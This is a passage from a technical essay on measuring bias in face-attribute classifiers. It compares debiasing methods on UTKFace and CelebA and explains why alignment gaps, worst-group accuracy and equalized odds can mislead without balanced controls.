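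The ranking of methods on CelebA also depends on the metric. In Zhu and colleagues' results for heavy makeup, Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure scores higher than GroupDRO on unbiased accuracy (66.2% to 64.9%) but lower on bias-conflicting accuracy (45.5% to 50.2%).

### Results since 2021

Several later papers reuse Hong and Yang's task, so their results form an informal leaderboard. FLAC, from 2023, first trains a separate network to recognise the bias attribute. It then takes pairs of faces that share either the target or the bias attribute, but not both, and trains the main network to represent a pair as similar when the separate network represents it as different, and vice versa. A variant called FLAC-B uses a biased gender classifier, trained in the usual way, as the separate network.

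*BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) adds features that encode the bias attribute to the main network's representation during training, just before the final layer. Because these features are already supplied, the main network would barely lower its training loss by learning them itself. After this training, the method removes the added features and retrains only the final layer.

Deng and Yang (2025), in *Context-Enriched Contrastive Loss*, propose ConTeX, a contrastive loss with one term that separates images with different labels and another that keeps two altered copies of the same photograph closer to each other than to any other image. Wang and colleagues' method, MDN, uses a larger margin for bias-conflicting images than for bias-aligned ones, and sets the margins using a balanced set resampled from the training data.

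| Method | Age: unbiased | Age: conflicting | Age: aligned | Race: unbiased | Race: conflicting | Race: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiasCon + BiasBal (2021) | 79.1 | 71.7 | 86.5 | 91.0 | 89.2 | 92.8 |
| FLAC, standard loss (2023) | 78.7 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 91.6 |
| FLAC, contrastive loss (2023) | 80.6 | 71.6 | 89.6 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| FLAC-B (2023) | 80.7 | 77.0 | 84.4 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 89.6 |
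| MDN (2024) | 78.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 | – | – | – |
| BAdd (2025) | 80.3 | 73.6 | 87.0 | 92.2 | 93.3 | 91.1 |
| ConTeX (2025) | 79.0 | – | – | 90.8 | – | – |

The best published unbiased accuracy in this table has risen since 2021 from 79.1 to 80.7 for age and from 91.0 to 92.2 for race. Progress has been slow, and the gain for age came before BAdd and ConTeX.

The FLAC numbers are the easiest to compare with the 2021 ones because Sarridis and colleagues used Hong and Yang's test sets and the same type of network, image size (64 by 64) and number of epochs (20). They also copied most of the older results from Hong and Yang's table. They averaged their own results over five seeds instead of three. The main difference is the information available to the methods. Standard FLAC doesn't use the age labels in the biased training set, but it uses a separate network trained to predict age on another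 face dataset, FairFace. That network's predictions are nearly as good as the labels, since it gets 98.8% of the UTKFace age brackets right.

BAdd uses the same two scores and the same copied baselines, so its numbers are also broadly comparable, but its comparison table is selective. With age as the bias attribute, Sarridis and colleagues report a 1.9-point improvement over the second-best method on conflicting faces, from the combination's 71.7 to BAdd's 73.6. The table leaves out BiasBal on its own, which scored 76.7 in 2021, and FLAC-B and FLAC with the standard loss, which scored 77.0 and 81.1 in a paper by the same four people. Given those scores, BAdd's result on conflicting faces is unremarkable for age. For race it is level with FLAC-B, at 93.3 against 93.2. The claim of an improvement for age depends on which rows are in the table, but I don't think this makes BAdd a bad method,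 since its unbiased scores are among the best and high conflicting accuracy isn't obviously desirable.

The ConTeX results are only partly comparable with Hong and Yang's. Deng and Yang say they follow Hong and Yang's design, and their scores for ordinary training (72.0 for age and 87.4 for race) are almost identical. But they describe an encoder that starts from random weights, learns from the contrastive loss and is then frozen, with a new linear layer trained on top. Hong and Yang started from ImageNet weights and trained the whole network on the task. This difference could help or hurt ConTeX, which has no ImageNet training but has a separate stage for training its features.

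ConTeX has the best scores in its own UTKFace table, but that table includes only BiasCon, not BiasBal or the combination of the two. Hong and Yang's combination scored 0.1 points higher than ConTeX for age and 0.2 higher for race, well within the reported variation. Deng and Yang also report only unbiased accuracy, so ConTeX's 79.0 could mean that it classifies 58% of conflicting faces and all aligned faces correctly, the reverse, or anything in between.

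Wang and colleagues tested MDN in a setup similar to Hong and Yang's, with the same type of pretrained network and the same image size, but trained for 40 epochs. For ordinary training, they report 72.2% unbiased accuracy and 45.7% bias-conflicting accuracy, close to the 72.3% and 46.5% that Hong and Yang reported in 2021, so a rough comparison between the two papers seems safe.

### When conflicting accuracy overtakes aligned accuracy

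With age as the bias attribute, FLAC with the standard loss classifies 81.1% of bias-conflicting faces correctly but only 76.3% of bias-aligned ones, an alignment gap of −4.8 points. One possible explanation is overcorrection, where a method that discourages the use of age leads the network to treat adulthood as evidence that a person is female. Such a network still relies on age, but in the opposite direction, so it makes more mistakes on men and girls and fewer on women and boys.

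Conflicting accuracy can be a misleading headline figure because it doesn't count errors on bias-aligned faces. The abstract of the FLAC paper reports that FLAC surpasses the state of the art on UTKFace by 21.9%. This is the difference in conflicting accuracy, with age as the bias attribute, between FLAC with the standard loss (81.1%) and SoftCon (59.2%), a version of BiasCon that doesn't need bias labels. FLAC is still the better classifier on a balanced population, but its unbiased accuracy is only 4.1 points higher, because SoftCon gets about 90.0% of aligned faces right and FLAC gets 76.3%. FLAC's unbiased accuracy is also slightly below that of Hong and Yang's combination, which uses bias labels.

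A small negative gap may be noise. With race as the bias attribute, domain-independent training scores 89.1 on conflicting faces and 88.7 on aligned ones, but the standard error of its conflicting accuracy is 1.6 points. Larger negative gaps don't prove overcorrection, since the conflicting faces may be easier to classify.

The gap can be negative even without any bias correction. Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CelebA to predict the "attractive" label, with age as the bias attribute. Its unbiased accuracy was 79.0% and its conflicting accuracy was 80.9%, so its aligned accuracy must have been about 77.1%. Wang and colleagues define the conflicting images as the smaller group within each target class. If most people in both classes are young, as seems likely for a collection of celebrities, all the older people count as "conflicting", just as all the men would in the uncut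 blond-hair task. The gap would then compare accuracy on young and old people, and would not measure whether the network uses youth as a cue for attractiveness.

### What the worst group and equalized odds add

Unbiased and conflicting accuracy together determine aligned accuracy, but they don't say how the errors divide between women and boys, or between men and girls. Wang and colleagues also published worst-group accuracy and equalized odds for the gender task with age as the bias attribute, which makes it possible to go a little further. "BM" in this table is a method that changes how often training draws on images from each group:

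| Method | Unbiased | Conflicting | Aligned, recovered | Gap | Worst group | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.2 | 45.7 | 98.7 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 52.9 |
| Domain-independent | 74.9 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 35.7 | 23.8 | 36.8 |
| BM | 78.7 | 72.5 | 84.9 | 12.4 | 56.6 | 28.7 |
| MDN | 78.3 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 24.0 |

With ordinary training, one group has an accuracy of 6.5%. The aligned groups average 98.7%, so it must be one of the two conflicting groups. Those average 45.7%, which means the other conflicting group must score about 84.9%. The network gets nearly everyone in one conflicting group wrong and does quite well on the other. The usual summary, that it is near chance on conflicting faces, therefore describes neither group. Hong and Yang's training counts, with few women and a surplus of males, suggest that the women are the 6.5% group.

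The ranking changes again here. BM has a slightly higher unbiased accuracy than MDN, but its worst group does 4.7 points worse.

MDN's alignment gap has almost closed, at 3.1 points, but its equalized odds difference is still 24.0. Let x = G − W and y = M − B. The equalized odds difference is (abs(x) + abs(y)) / 2, which always equals the larger of abs(x + y) / 2 and abs(x − y) / 2. The first is the size of the alignment gap. The second, which is the larger one for MDN, is the size of the difference between average accuracy on children, (G + B) / 2, and average accuracy on adults, (M + W) / 2.

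With two genders and two age brackets, this version of the equalized odds difference is always the larger of the alignment gap and the difference in accuracy between the age brackets. For ordinary training the alignment gap is larger, which is why the two columns agree at 52.9. That agreement also supports the equal weighting used to recover the accuracies in this table. For MDN, the 24.0 must be the difference between the brackets, so MDN recognises gender much better in one age bracket than in the other, but the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

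Whether that counts against MDN depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants the classifier to work equally well for adults and children should care about the 24 points. Someone testing whether the network uses age to predict gender should look mainly at the 3.1, because a classifier can be more accurate for one age group without favouring "female" for children or "male" for adults.

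## Does a gap prove that the model uses the bias attribute?

A gap alone does not prove that the model uses the bias attribute. With equal group weights, an alignment gap shows that the classifier predicts "male" more often for adults than for children, on test photographs where both genders are equally common at both ages. The training correlation is only one possible cause of this difference. The size of the gap also depends heavily on how easy gender is to see, and a classifier can use age and still have no gap.

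### Why differences in difficulty cancel

Any four group accuracies can be split into an overall level u, an age effect a, a gender effect g and a remainder i:

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Men | u + a + g + i |
| Girls | u − a − g + i |
| Boys | u − a + g − i |
| Women | u + a − g − i |

If the classifier is more accurate on adults than on children, a is large and nothing else changes. If it is better at recognising males, g is large. Both effects cancel in the averages, because each half of the test has one adult group and one child group, and one male group and one female group. Aligned accuracy is therefore u + i, conflicting accuracy is u − i, and the gap is 2i. Statisticians call the gap an interaction contrast. It is zero unless the effect of gender on accuracy differs between adults and children.

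In a balanced test, the gap also equals the percentage of adults the classifier labels "male" minus the percentage of children it labels "male". It gives that label to M% of the men and (100 − W)% of the women, which is (M + 100 − W) / 2 percent of the adults. For children the figure is (B + 100 − G) / 2. The difference is (M + G − B − W) / 2, which is the gap.

An old test of commercial software has good examples of both patterns. Ngan and Grother (2015), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms*, ran gender classifiers on about 240,000 visa photographs at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. These are their accuracies for people aged 31 to 40 and children up to 10, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

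| Algorithm | Men | Women | Boys | Girls | Adults minus children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E32D (NEC) | 98.9 | 97.0 | 72.1 | 68.0 | 27.9 | −1.1 |
| C30D (Neurotechnology) | 94.4 | 97.9 | 20.3 | 90.2 | 40.9 | 33.2 |
| P30D (Zhuhai-Yisheng) | 96.9 | 92.6 | 16.3 | 93.6 | 39.8 | 40.8 |

NEC's algorithm is 28 points less accurate on children than on adults, but it misclassifies boys and girls about equally often, so it has almost no gap. P30D labels five out of six boys as female, and its gap is 41 points.

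These results don't show whether P30D uses age. The vendors trained their algorithms themselves and the test treated them as black boxes, so the figures can't show whether gender was correlated with age in the training data. Ngan and Grother warn that their results "do not determine cause". They also mention claims that boys' and girls' faces have very similar bone structure. An algorithm that detects the features of a grown man, and outputs "female" when it finds none, would produce P30D's pattern even if its developers had trained it only on adults.

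### When large groups count for more

The cancellation depends on equal weights. Suppose a hypothetical classifier gets 95% of adults and 75% of children right, regardless of gender, and has learned no association between gender and age. If adults and children count equally within each accuracy, its aligned and conflicting accuracies are both 85%.

Now suppose that somebody pools the images instead of averaging the groups, and that the test groups have the same proportions as Hong and Yang's training set for age (8,229 men, 1,346 girls, 822 boys and 134 women):

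- Aligned accuracy is (8,229 × 95 + 1,346 × 75) / 9,575 = 92.2%.
- Conflicting accuracy is (822 × 75 + 134 × 95) / 956 = 77.8%.

The 14-point gap appears even though the model doesn't use the bias attribute. The aligned images are 86% adults and the conflicting ones are 86% children, so the comparison is mostly between adults and children. Making the two groups the same size wouldn't help, because the mix of ages within each would stay the same.

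Pooling can also hide part of a gap. Wang and colleagues' ordinarily trained network scored 6.5% on one conflicting group and, by subtraction, about 84.9% on the other. If the women are the 6.5% group, as the training counts suggest, pooling in these proportions would raise the network's conflicting accuracy from 45.7% to about 74% and reduce the gap from 53 points to about 25.

### The gap of an ideal classifier

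Even when the groups have equal weights, a classifier that makes the best possible use of its training data can have a large gap. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that the network learned an easy cue in place of the right one. A simple mathematical model shows how large the gap can be for such a classifier.

Let x be a number that sums up all the evidence about gender in a photograph apart from age. It is normally distributed with variance 1, and its mean is m for males and −m for females. A large m means that gender is easy to see. In training, the two genders are equally common, and a share r of each is bias-aligned. Anyone can tell an adult from a child, and among people of the same gender, x does not depend on age.

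The ideal classifier adds up log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the person is male:

1. The evidence x contributes the log of the ratio of the two bell curves, −(x − m)²/2 + (x + m)²/2, which simplifies to 2mx.
2. Age contributes L = log(r / (1 − r)) for an adult and −L for a child.
3. The classifier answers "male" if the total is above zero. For an adult that means x > −L/2m, and for a child it means x > L/2m.
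4. Men and boys both have x centred on m. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, the classifier gets Φ(m + L/2m) of the men right and Φ(m − L/2m) of the boys. By symmetry, girls have the same accuracy as men, and women the same as boys.

With r = 0.9, L is log 9, or about 2.2. The results for four values of m are:

| m | Accuracy without using age | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
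| 0.5 | 69.1 | 99.7 | 4.5 | 95.2 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 98.2 | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 |

All four classifiers give age the same weight. An adult face multiplies the odds of "male" by nine, and a child's face divides them by nine. When x is zero, the rest of the face provides no evidence either way, and each classifier gives an adult face a 90% probability of being male. Yet the gap ranges from 95 points to less than half a point. A bigger gap on one task than on another therefore doesn't show that the classifier gives the bias attribute more weight there, because the rest of the face may just be less informative on that task.

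In this model, the gap does measure one kind of reliance, the share of faces for which age decides the answer. If x is fixed and the face changes from adult to child, the answer flips only if x lies between −L/2m and L/2m. The share of faces in that range is Φ(m + L/2m) − Φ(m − L/2m), which is exactly the gap. The gap does not measure the weight on age alone, because it also depends on the strength of the other evidence.

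The same problem affects comparisons between networks on a single task. A newer backbone that is better at recognizing gender has a larger m, so its gap is smaller even if it gives age the same weight as the old one.

The row for m = 1 looks a lot like Hong and Yang's result for ordinary training with age as the bias attribute, where the aligned and conflicting accuracies were 98.1% and 46.5%. This is a coincidence, because the model is an illustration rather than a fit to their data, and it leaves out the surplus of males in their training set. With their actual counts, and still with m = 1, the ideal classifier gets 99.9% of men, 89.4% of girls, 77.4% of boys and only 14.5% of women right. The conflicting average is still 46%, but the split between boys and women is now much like the one in Wang and colleagues' results. Even this version assumes that gender is as easy to see in a toddler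 as in an adult, so the likeness is weak evidence. But it does show that a network trained on that set could have terrible accuracy on women without being a bad learner.

Ordinary training rewards a model for using age. At m = 1, doing so raises accuracy from 84.1% to 93.0% on data like the training set, but lowers it from 84.1% to 72.1% on a balanced test set.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) makes a related point using a similar model, in which the spurious feature is also a noisy measurement. The best linear rule for aligned images gives this feature a positive weight, and the best one for conflicting images gives it a negative weight of the same size, so no single linear rule is best for both.

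### Too much reliance, or just enough?

If some use of the attribute is optimal, one might want to count only the use beyond that level. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) did this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* for artificial data with two features, a "core" feature and a "shortcut" that was less reliable but easier to extract. They tested each trained network on a grid of 900 points and measured how closely its decisions followed the shortcut rather than the core feature. They then subtracted the same score for the best possible classifier and called the difference the shortcut bias.

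Linear networks were close to optimal, but networks with nonlinear hidden units relied on the shortcut too much, and deeper ones more so. When the shortcut's signal was strong enough, networks could rely on it over the other feature even when it was less reliable. A ResNet-18, the type of network that Hong and Yang used, also relied more on the larger shape in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, even when the smaller one was a better guide to the label. Over-reliance therefore does happen, and we can't explain every gap by saying that an ideal classifier would have one too. But Hermann and colleagues could measure the excess only because they had generated the data and could calculate the optimum, which nobody can calculate for photographs of faces.

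By contrast, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) treats a drop in accuracy as a direct measure of model bias. For each class, it sorts the images by how strongly they contain the usual spurious cues, such as water around an otter, and compares accuracy at the two ends. All 89 models in the study did worse on the images with weak cues. Very different kinds of models also tended to have large drops on the same classes, as one would expect if much of the drop came from the class itself, since an otter on a lawn may just be hard to recognise. The drop seems a reasonable warning that a model will do worse when the cues are missing, but as a measure of how much the model relies on them, it has the same weakness as the alignment gap.

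### Removing the training odds

The model also explains what BiasBal, Hong and Yang's bias-balanced correction, does. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a gender given the photograph and the age is

p(y|x, b) = p(x|y, b) × p(y|b) / p(x|b)

where y is the gender and b the age bracket. Hong and Yang assume that p(x|y, b), the way that men, women, boys and girls look, is the same in the training set as in a balanced population. Only p(y|b), the share of each gender within an age bracket, differs. Statisticians call this a prior shift. In the Gaussian model, 2mx comes from the appearance of the face and the extra L or −L comes from the prior.

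BiasBal supplies the prior during training, so the network only has to learn 2mx. At test time it uses only 2mx, so the accuracy is Φ(m) in every group and the gap is zero.

At m = 1 this correction raises conflicting accuracy from 46.1% to 84.1% and lowers aligned accuracy from 98.2% to 84.1%. The real network's accuracies on UTKFace moved in the same directions. Many of the correct answers about men and girls had come from their age, and the correction removes those along with errors on women and boys. The drop in aligned accuracy therefore needn't mean that the method has damaged the network's ability to recognise gender.

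Hong and Yang's proof assumes that the photograph completely determines age. That is a fair assumption when one bracket stops at 10 and the other starts at 20. It would be weaker if the brackets met at a single age, because people just above and just below that age look much the same.

In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to cases without bias labels. They take CLIP's features, remove the directions that correspond to the class names, and train a deliberately biased classifier on what is left. The images it misclassifies serve as a guess at the conflicting groups. They then train a linear classifier to predict the guessed group, adding the log of each group's share during training, and sum the group weights within each class. They prove that this correction minimises the average of the group error rates if the groups and their shares are right.

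That average is 100% minus the unbiased accuracy. A guarantee about it does not ensure that the classifier ignores the bias attribute, because the best classifier for a balanced population may still need to use the person's age.

### A gap without a training correlation

Suppose that x mostly measures how heavy the jaw and brow are, and that both get heavier as people of either gender grow up. This shifts x up by c in adults and down by c in children. A classifier that uses only x, and predicts "male" whenever x is positive, has an accuracy of Φ(m + c) on aligned faces and Φ(m − c) on conflicting faces. With m = 1 and c = 1.1, these accuracies are 98% and 46%, the same as before.

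Training on perfectly balanced data could produce this classifier. It never estimates the person's age, and it has not learned to associate being an adult with being male. To remove the gap, it would have to estimate the person's age and then compare the jaw with what is normal at that age.

Something like this seems to happen with real faces. The BalancedFace collection in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* aims for equal shares of every combination of age, race and gender, so age should say little or nothing about gender in it. A classifier trained on it recognised 80.2% of girls aged 3 to 9 but only 54.8% of boys. Combining these figures with those for three adult age groups gives three different gaps:

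| Adults compared with children aged 3 to 9 | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 73.0 | 81.9 | 8 |
| 40–49 | 82.9 | 72.1 | 18 |
| 60–69 | 85.5 | 63.2 | 24 |

Across these four age groups, the classifier answers "male" more often for older faces, from 37% for children aged 3 to 9 to 61% for people in their sixties. The trend doesn't extend to the youngest and oldest faces, where the figure is about 50% for children under 3 and 54% for people aged 70 and over. Measured against children aged 3 to 9, the gap is still 8 to 24 points, depending on the adult age group, and no correlation in the training data explains it. The drop in accuracy for women between their twenties and their sixties also resembles the 2015 vendor test, where every algorithm was worse at recognising older women.

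*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) found the same mismatch between data and behaviour in classifiers of other face attributes. Some classifiers linked attributes that were uncorrelated in the data, and a correlation between two attributes did not always lead a classifier to use the same features for both.

A better way of scoring the test results would not be enough to tell the jaw classifier from the one that learned "adults are male". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that test results alone can't settle this kind of question. They describe two situations with a lender, a protected attribute such as race, and a score that predicts whether people repay.

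- In Scenario I, the score is the sum of the attribute and a feature that is unrelated to it once one knows who repays. This is the Gaussian model above, with m = 1 and L = 2. With a cut-off at zero, aligned accuracy is 97.7% and conflicting accuracy is 50%.
- In Scenario II, the score is simply the person's wealth. Wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, but it differs between the races.

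Using wealth looks much more defensible than using race directly, which looks like profiling. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that the score, the attribute and the outcome have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Any measure calculated from those three must therefore be the same in both, including the alignment gap, worst-group accuracy, equalized odds and every other score in the previous section. More test photographs wouldn't help, since the proof holds even with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

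CelebA's "attractive" label might be a case of Scenario II. If the annotators judged people mainly by their skin, a classifier that does the same will have a gap between young and old faces, even if it uses nothing else that varies with age. Whether that counts as "using age" is partly a matter of definition, and we can't settle it by measuring accuracy.

### No gap, but still using age

Suppose a gender classifier estimates each person's age, then uses facial features to classify adults but guesses at random for children. If it is right for 95% of both men and women and 50% of both boys and girls, its gap is zero. Its answers still depend heavily on age, which equalized odds would reveal.

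But equal accuracy in all four groups doesn't prove that a model ignores the bias attribute either. Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios each have a corrected score that satisfies equalized odds and, with a cut-off at zero, is right 84.1% of the time in every group. The test results are again identical, although the Scenario I score leaves out the attribute, which here is race. The Scenario II score is wealth minus the attribute, so the lender has to look up each person's race to calculate it.

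The jaw classifier needed the second kind of correction. A debiasing method that closes the gap may have trained the network either to ignore age or to adjust for it. The two resulting networks would behave differently if someone edited a face to look older without changing the jaw.

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) cites the two scenarios as a reason to look beyond "observational" criteria, which depend only on the joint distribution of the data and the predictions. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (2020) proves a similar impossibility result. It concludes that counterfactual measures, which ask how the output would change if the attribute did, are necessary, but notes that they are hard to put into practice.

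A small gap can also mean that the test images are easy. In the table for the ideal classifier, the gap at m = 3 is 0.4 points even though age has full weight. No realistic test set of faces would reveal a gap that small. The classifier's reliance on age would only become visible on blurred or badly lit photographs, where the other evidence is weaker.

### Training the same network on balanced data

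A control experiment is the best reply to most of these doubts. A researcher can train the same network again on data in which age and gender are unrelated, then test both versions on the same photographs. Anything that makes boys hard to recognise will affect both versions. If the version trained on skewed data has a much larger gap, the training correlation is the likely cause of the difference.

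For this to work, the two training sets should have the same size and the same share of each gender. It is also best to keep the share of adults the same. For the age version of UTKFace, a suitable control would look like this:

| | Men | Boys | Women | Girls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Yang's training set | 8,229 | 822 | 134 | 1,346 | 10,531 |
| Balanced control | 7,188 | 1,863 | 1,175 | 305 | 10,531 |

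Both sets are 86% male and 79% adult, but in the control the share of adults is the same among males and females. A control with four equal groups would remove the surplus of males as well as the correlation, so if the gap closed, one couldn't tell which change was responsible. The control needs more than twice as many boys as the original, so one would have to check that UTKFace has enough. If it doesn't, both sets would have to be smaller.

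Hong and Yang's table of UTKFace results has no such control. Their 51.6-point gap for age is so large that the correlation very probably accounts for most of it. The 16.6-point gap for race is harder to interpret because nobody knows what it would have been with balanced data, and BalancedFace gives reason not to assume it would have been zero.

Some studies do include the comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) trains a baseline on balanced groups and a second model on skewed ones, with CelebA among the datasets. In one skewed set, the four groups have 25, 4,975, 4,975 and 25 images. The study tests both models on a set in which the attribute is balanced within each class, then compares their worst-group accuracies. A model that relies on the shortcut should score well below the baseline.

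Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They made one training set in which patients with effusion were on average 11 years older than the others, and another in which the ages matched. They also varied how much information about age the networks' representations contained. Among networks from which age could be read about equally well, error rates differed by an average of 47% per decade of life for those trained on the skewed set, compared with 1.6% for those trained on the balanced set.

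Brown and colleagues found a different pattern for acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients in the training data, the network's representation contained a lot of information about age, and the network missed acne more often in older people. The network could therefore have been using age as a shortcut. But when they increased or reduced the information about age, the differences in error rates did not change systematically, and they concluded that a shortcut was probably not the cause. The correlation between the amount of age information and the differences in error rates had a p-value of 0.07, so a weak effect is still possible.

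Equal numbers in the training data don't produce equal accuracy, so one has to measure the balanced control's gap and subtract it. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 networks to match faces to identities, with different proportions of men and women. The difference in accuracy between the genders was smallest when the training data had more male than female images. This gender effect would cancel in an alignment gap, but the BalancedFace figures show that interactions can also remain after balancing.

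The control may also use the attribute. A result labelled "Balanced dataset is not enough" in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) concerns linear models with fewer training examples than features. With the same targets and the same values of the spurious feature, one can construct test data on which the model with that feature is more accurate than the model without it, and other test data on which it is less accurate. The two models can differ only if the one with access to the feature gives it some weight, which can happen even if the feature is balanced against the target.

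Balancing can even change what a network learns about the target. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of a list of integers as odd or even. The shortcut was to check only whether the largest number was odd or even. None of the two-layer models learned a rule that generalised when the shortcut was right half the time, as in a balanced control, but 77% did when it was right 90% of the time. The paper suggests that the models quickly learn the examples that fit the shortcut, and that these examples then stop influencing training, so the exceptions drive further learning. Single-layer models showed the opposite trend and kept using the shortcut.

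The result is a reason to report the control's accuracy in all four groups along with its gap, even though odd and even sums are very different from faces and a pretrained network is unlikely to fail to learn gender from balanced photographs. If the control classifies gender much less accurately than the skewed version, the difference between their gaps does not isolate the effect of the correlation.

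## Why do scores change when age and gender swap roles?

A balanced control removes the training correlation and leaves the task alone. One can also keep the correlation and exchange the target with the bias attribute. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, did this on UTKFace while testing a training method that blends pairs of photographs to create extra bias-conflicting examples. They report only unbiased accuracy. The last column gives the largest alignment gap that each ordinary-training score allows, since aligned accuracy can't exceed 100%:

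| Target | Bias attribute | Ordinary training | SelecMix | Largest possible gap, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Age | 74.1 | 77.0 | 51.8 |
| Age | Gender | 92.0 | 92.1 | 16.0 |
| Gender | Race | 88.7 | 88.9 | 22.6 |
| Race | Gender | 77.7 | 78.6 | 44.5 |

Ordinary training scores 18 points higher when it predicts age with gender as the bias attribute than the other way round. For race and gender the difference is 11 points. The gap must shrink too, at least for age. It can't be more than 16 points when gender is the bias attribute, whereas Hong and Yang measured 51.6 points with age in that role. (Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure and the feature-swapping method from 2021 scored below ordinary training in all four rows.)

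Hwang and colleagues refer readers to Hong and Yang for the design. In that design, the age groups are 20 or over and 10 or under, the race groups are White and non-white, and 90.9% of the training images are bias-aligned. Hwang and colleagues don't report group counts, so it isn't clear whether they relabelled the same photographs for the swapped tasks or selected new ones. They again used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, this time training it for 40 epochs.

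The learning rate was 0.0005 when the target was age and 0.001 otherwise, so swapping age and gender also changes the learning rate. This probably matters little, because the rate was the same in both directions for the race pair, and the scores still differ greatly between them.

### Unequal groups

Hong and Yang's age version has far more men than girls, so age and gender don't predict each other equally well. If Hwang and colleagues kept the same photographs, the odds were:

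| Known attribute | What it suggests | Odds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Male | 61 to 1 |
| Child | Female | 1.6 to 1 |
| Male | Adult | 10 to 1 |
| Female | Child | 10 to 1 |

The lopsided odds in the first two rows make little difference to the ideal classifier from the previous section, so they probably don't explain the poor gender score. With these counts, and with both targets equally easy to see (m = 1), its unbiased accuracy is 70.3% for gender and 71.2% for age. The odds greatly reduce its accuracy on women but increase it on boys, so the average barely changes.

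The race version suggests the same thing. Its odds are between 8 and 12 to 1 in every row, whichever attribute is the target, yet the scores differ by 11 points. Unequal groups could matter more if the swapped tasks used different selections of photographs, but checking this would require the missing counts.

### A harder target or an easier bias attribute?

Some targets are harder to predict than others, even without a spurious correlation. The age network that Sarridis and colleagues trained on FairFace gets 98.8% of the UTKFace age brackets right, so telling adults from young children is nearly trivial. Telling boys from girls is harder. NEC's gender classifier in the 2015 vendor test averaged only 84.0% accuracy over men, women, boys and girls, even though it had almost no alignment gap.

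If those two figures were the ceilings, the tasks would differ by about 15 points even with balanced training data. The comparison is rough because the NEC figure comes from visa photographs and a newer network may do better on children. The age score of 92.0% is also about seven points below 98.8%, so gender may well reduce accuracy somewhat when it is the bias attribute, although the two numbers come from different tests.

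A swap changes the target and the bias attribute at the same time, so a lower score could come from a harder target or an easier bias attribute. Comparing rows that share one attribute helps a little. With gender as the bias attribute, accuracy is 92.0% when the target is age and 77.7% when it is race, and the difference presumably comes mostly from the target. The race target separates White people from everybody else, including Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, and that distinction is hard to see in a photograph.

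With gender as the target, accuracy is 74.1% when age is the bias attribute and 88.7% when race is. Young children make up half of a balanced test in the age version and probably much less of the race version, which keeps people of every age, so gender is likely easier to see in the race version. This comparison therefore also can't show whether the lower score comes from stronger reliance on age or from gender being harder to see.

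### A direct contest between attributes

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, avoided the problem by having no designated target. They made several attributes equally good predictors of the label and looked at which one the network followed. The procedure takes its name from a psychological test in which people sort cards by an unstated rule. On UTKFace it works like this:

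1. Reduce race, gender and age to two classes each. Age becomes two intervals with equal numbers of people, and race keeps two of its five categories.
2. Train only on images in which all three attributes agree, for example younger men of one race against older women of another. Any one of the three then predicts the label perfectly, and the training set has no conflicting images at all.
3. Test on all eight combinations, weighted equally, and score the same answers three times, once against each attribute.

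If a network uses only race, it scores 100% for race and 50% for each of the other two attributes. If it follows the majority of the three attributes, it scores 75% for each.

Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network (a plain feed-forward network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer), each from ten random initializations. All three relied most on race, then gender, then age. Without race as a cue, they relied more on gender than on age.

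No single attribute accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those they were trained on. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. That is possible, but a network that combined the three labelled attributes would produce the same pattern.

One proposed explanation is that more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. To test this, researchers trained networks to follow one chosen attribute, then shifted the weights by a random amount and retrained the networks on the ambiguous images. Networks that followed race could be shifted the most before they stopped following it, and networks that followed age could be shifted the least. However, the retrained face networks did not clearly settle on any one attribute, so the evidence is weaker for faces than for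 the artificial shapes in the same study.

Scimeca and colleagues also estimated how complex each attribute of the coloured shapes is by finding the smallest network that could memorise its labels with under 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights could not do this for orientation. This order closely matches the networks' order of preference. But they did not repeat the measurement on faces, so their view that networks favour race because skin colour is a simple cue rests on an analogy with the shapes.

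### Why the two rankings disagree

If high unbiased accuracy means that the target is easier to learn than the bias attribute, the SelecMix scores imply that age is the easiest, followed by gender and then race. Scimeca and colleagues found the reverse order.

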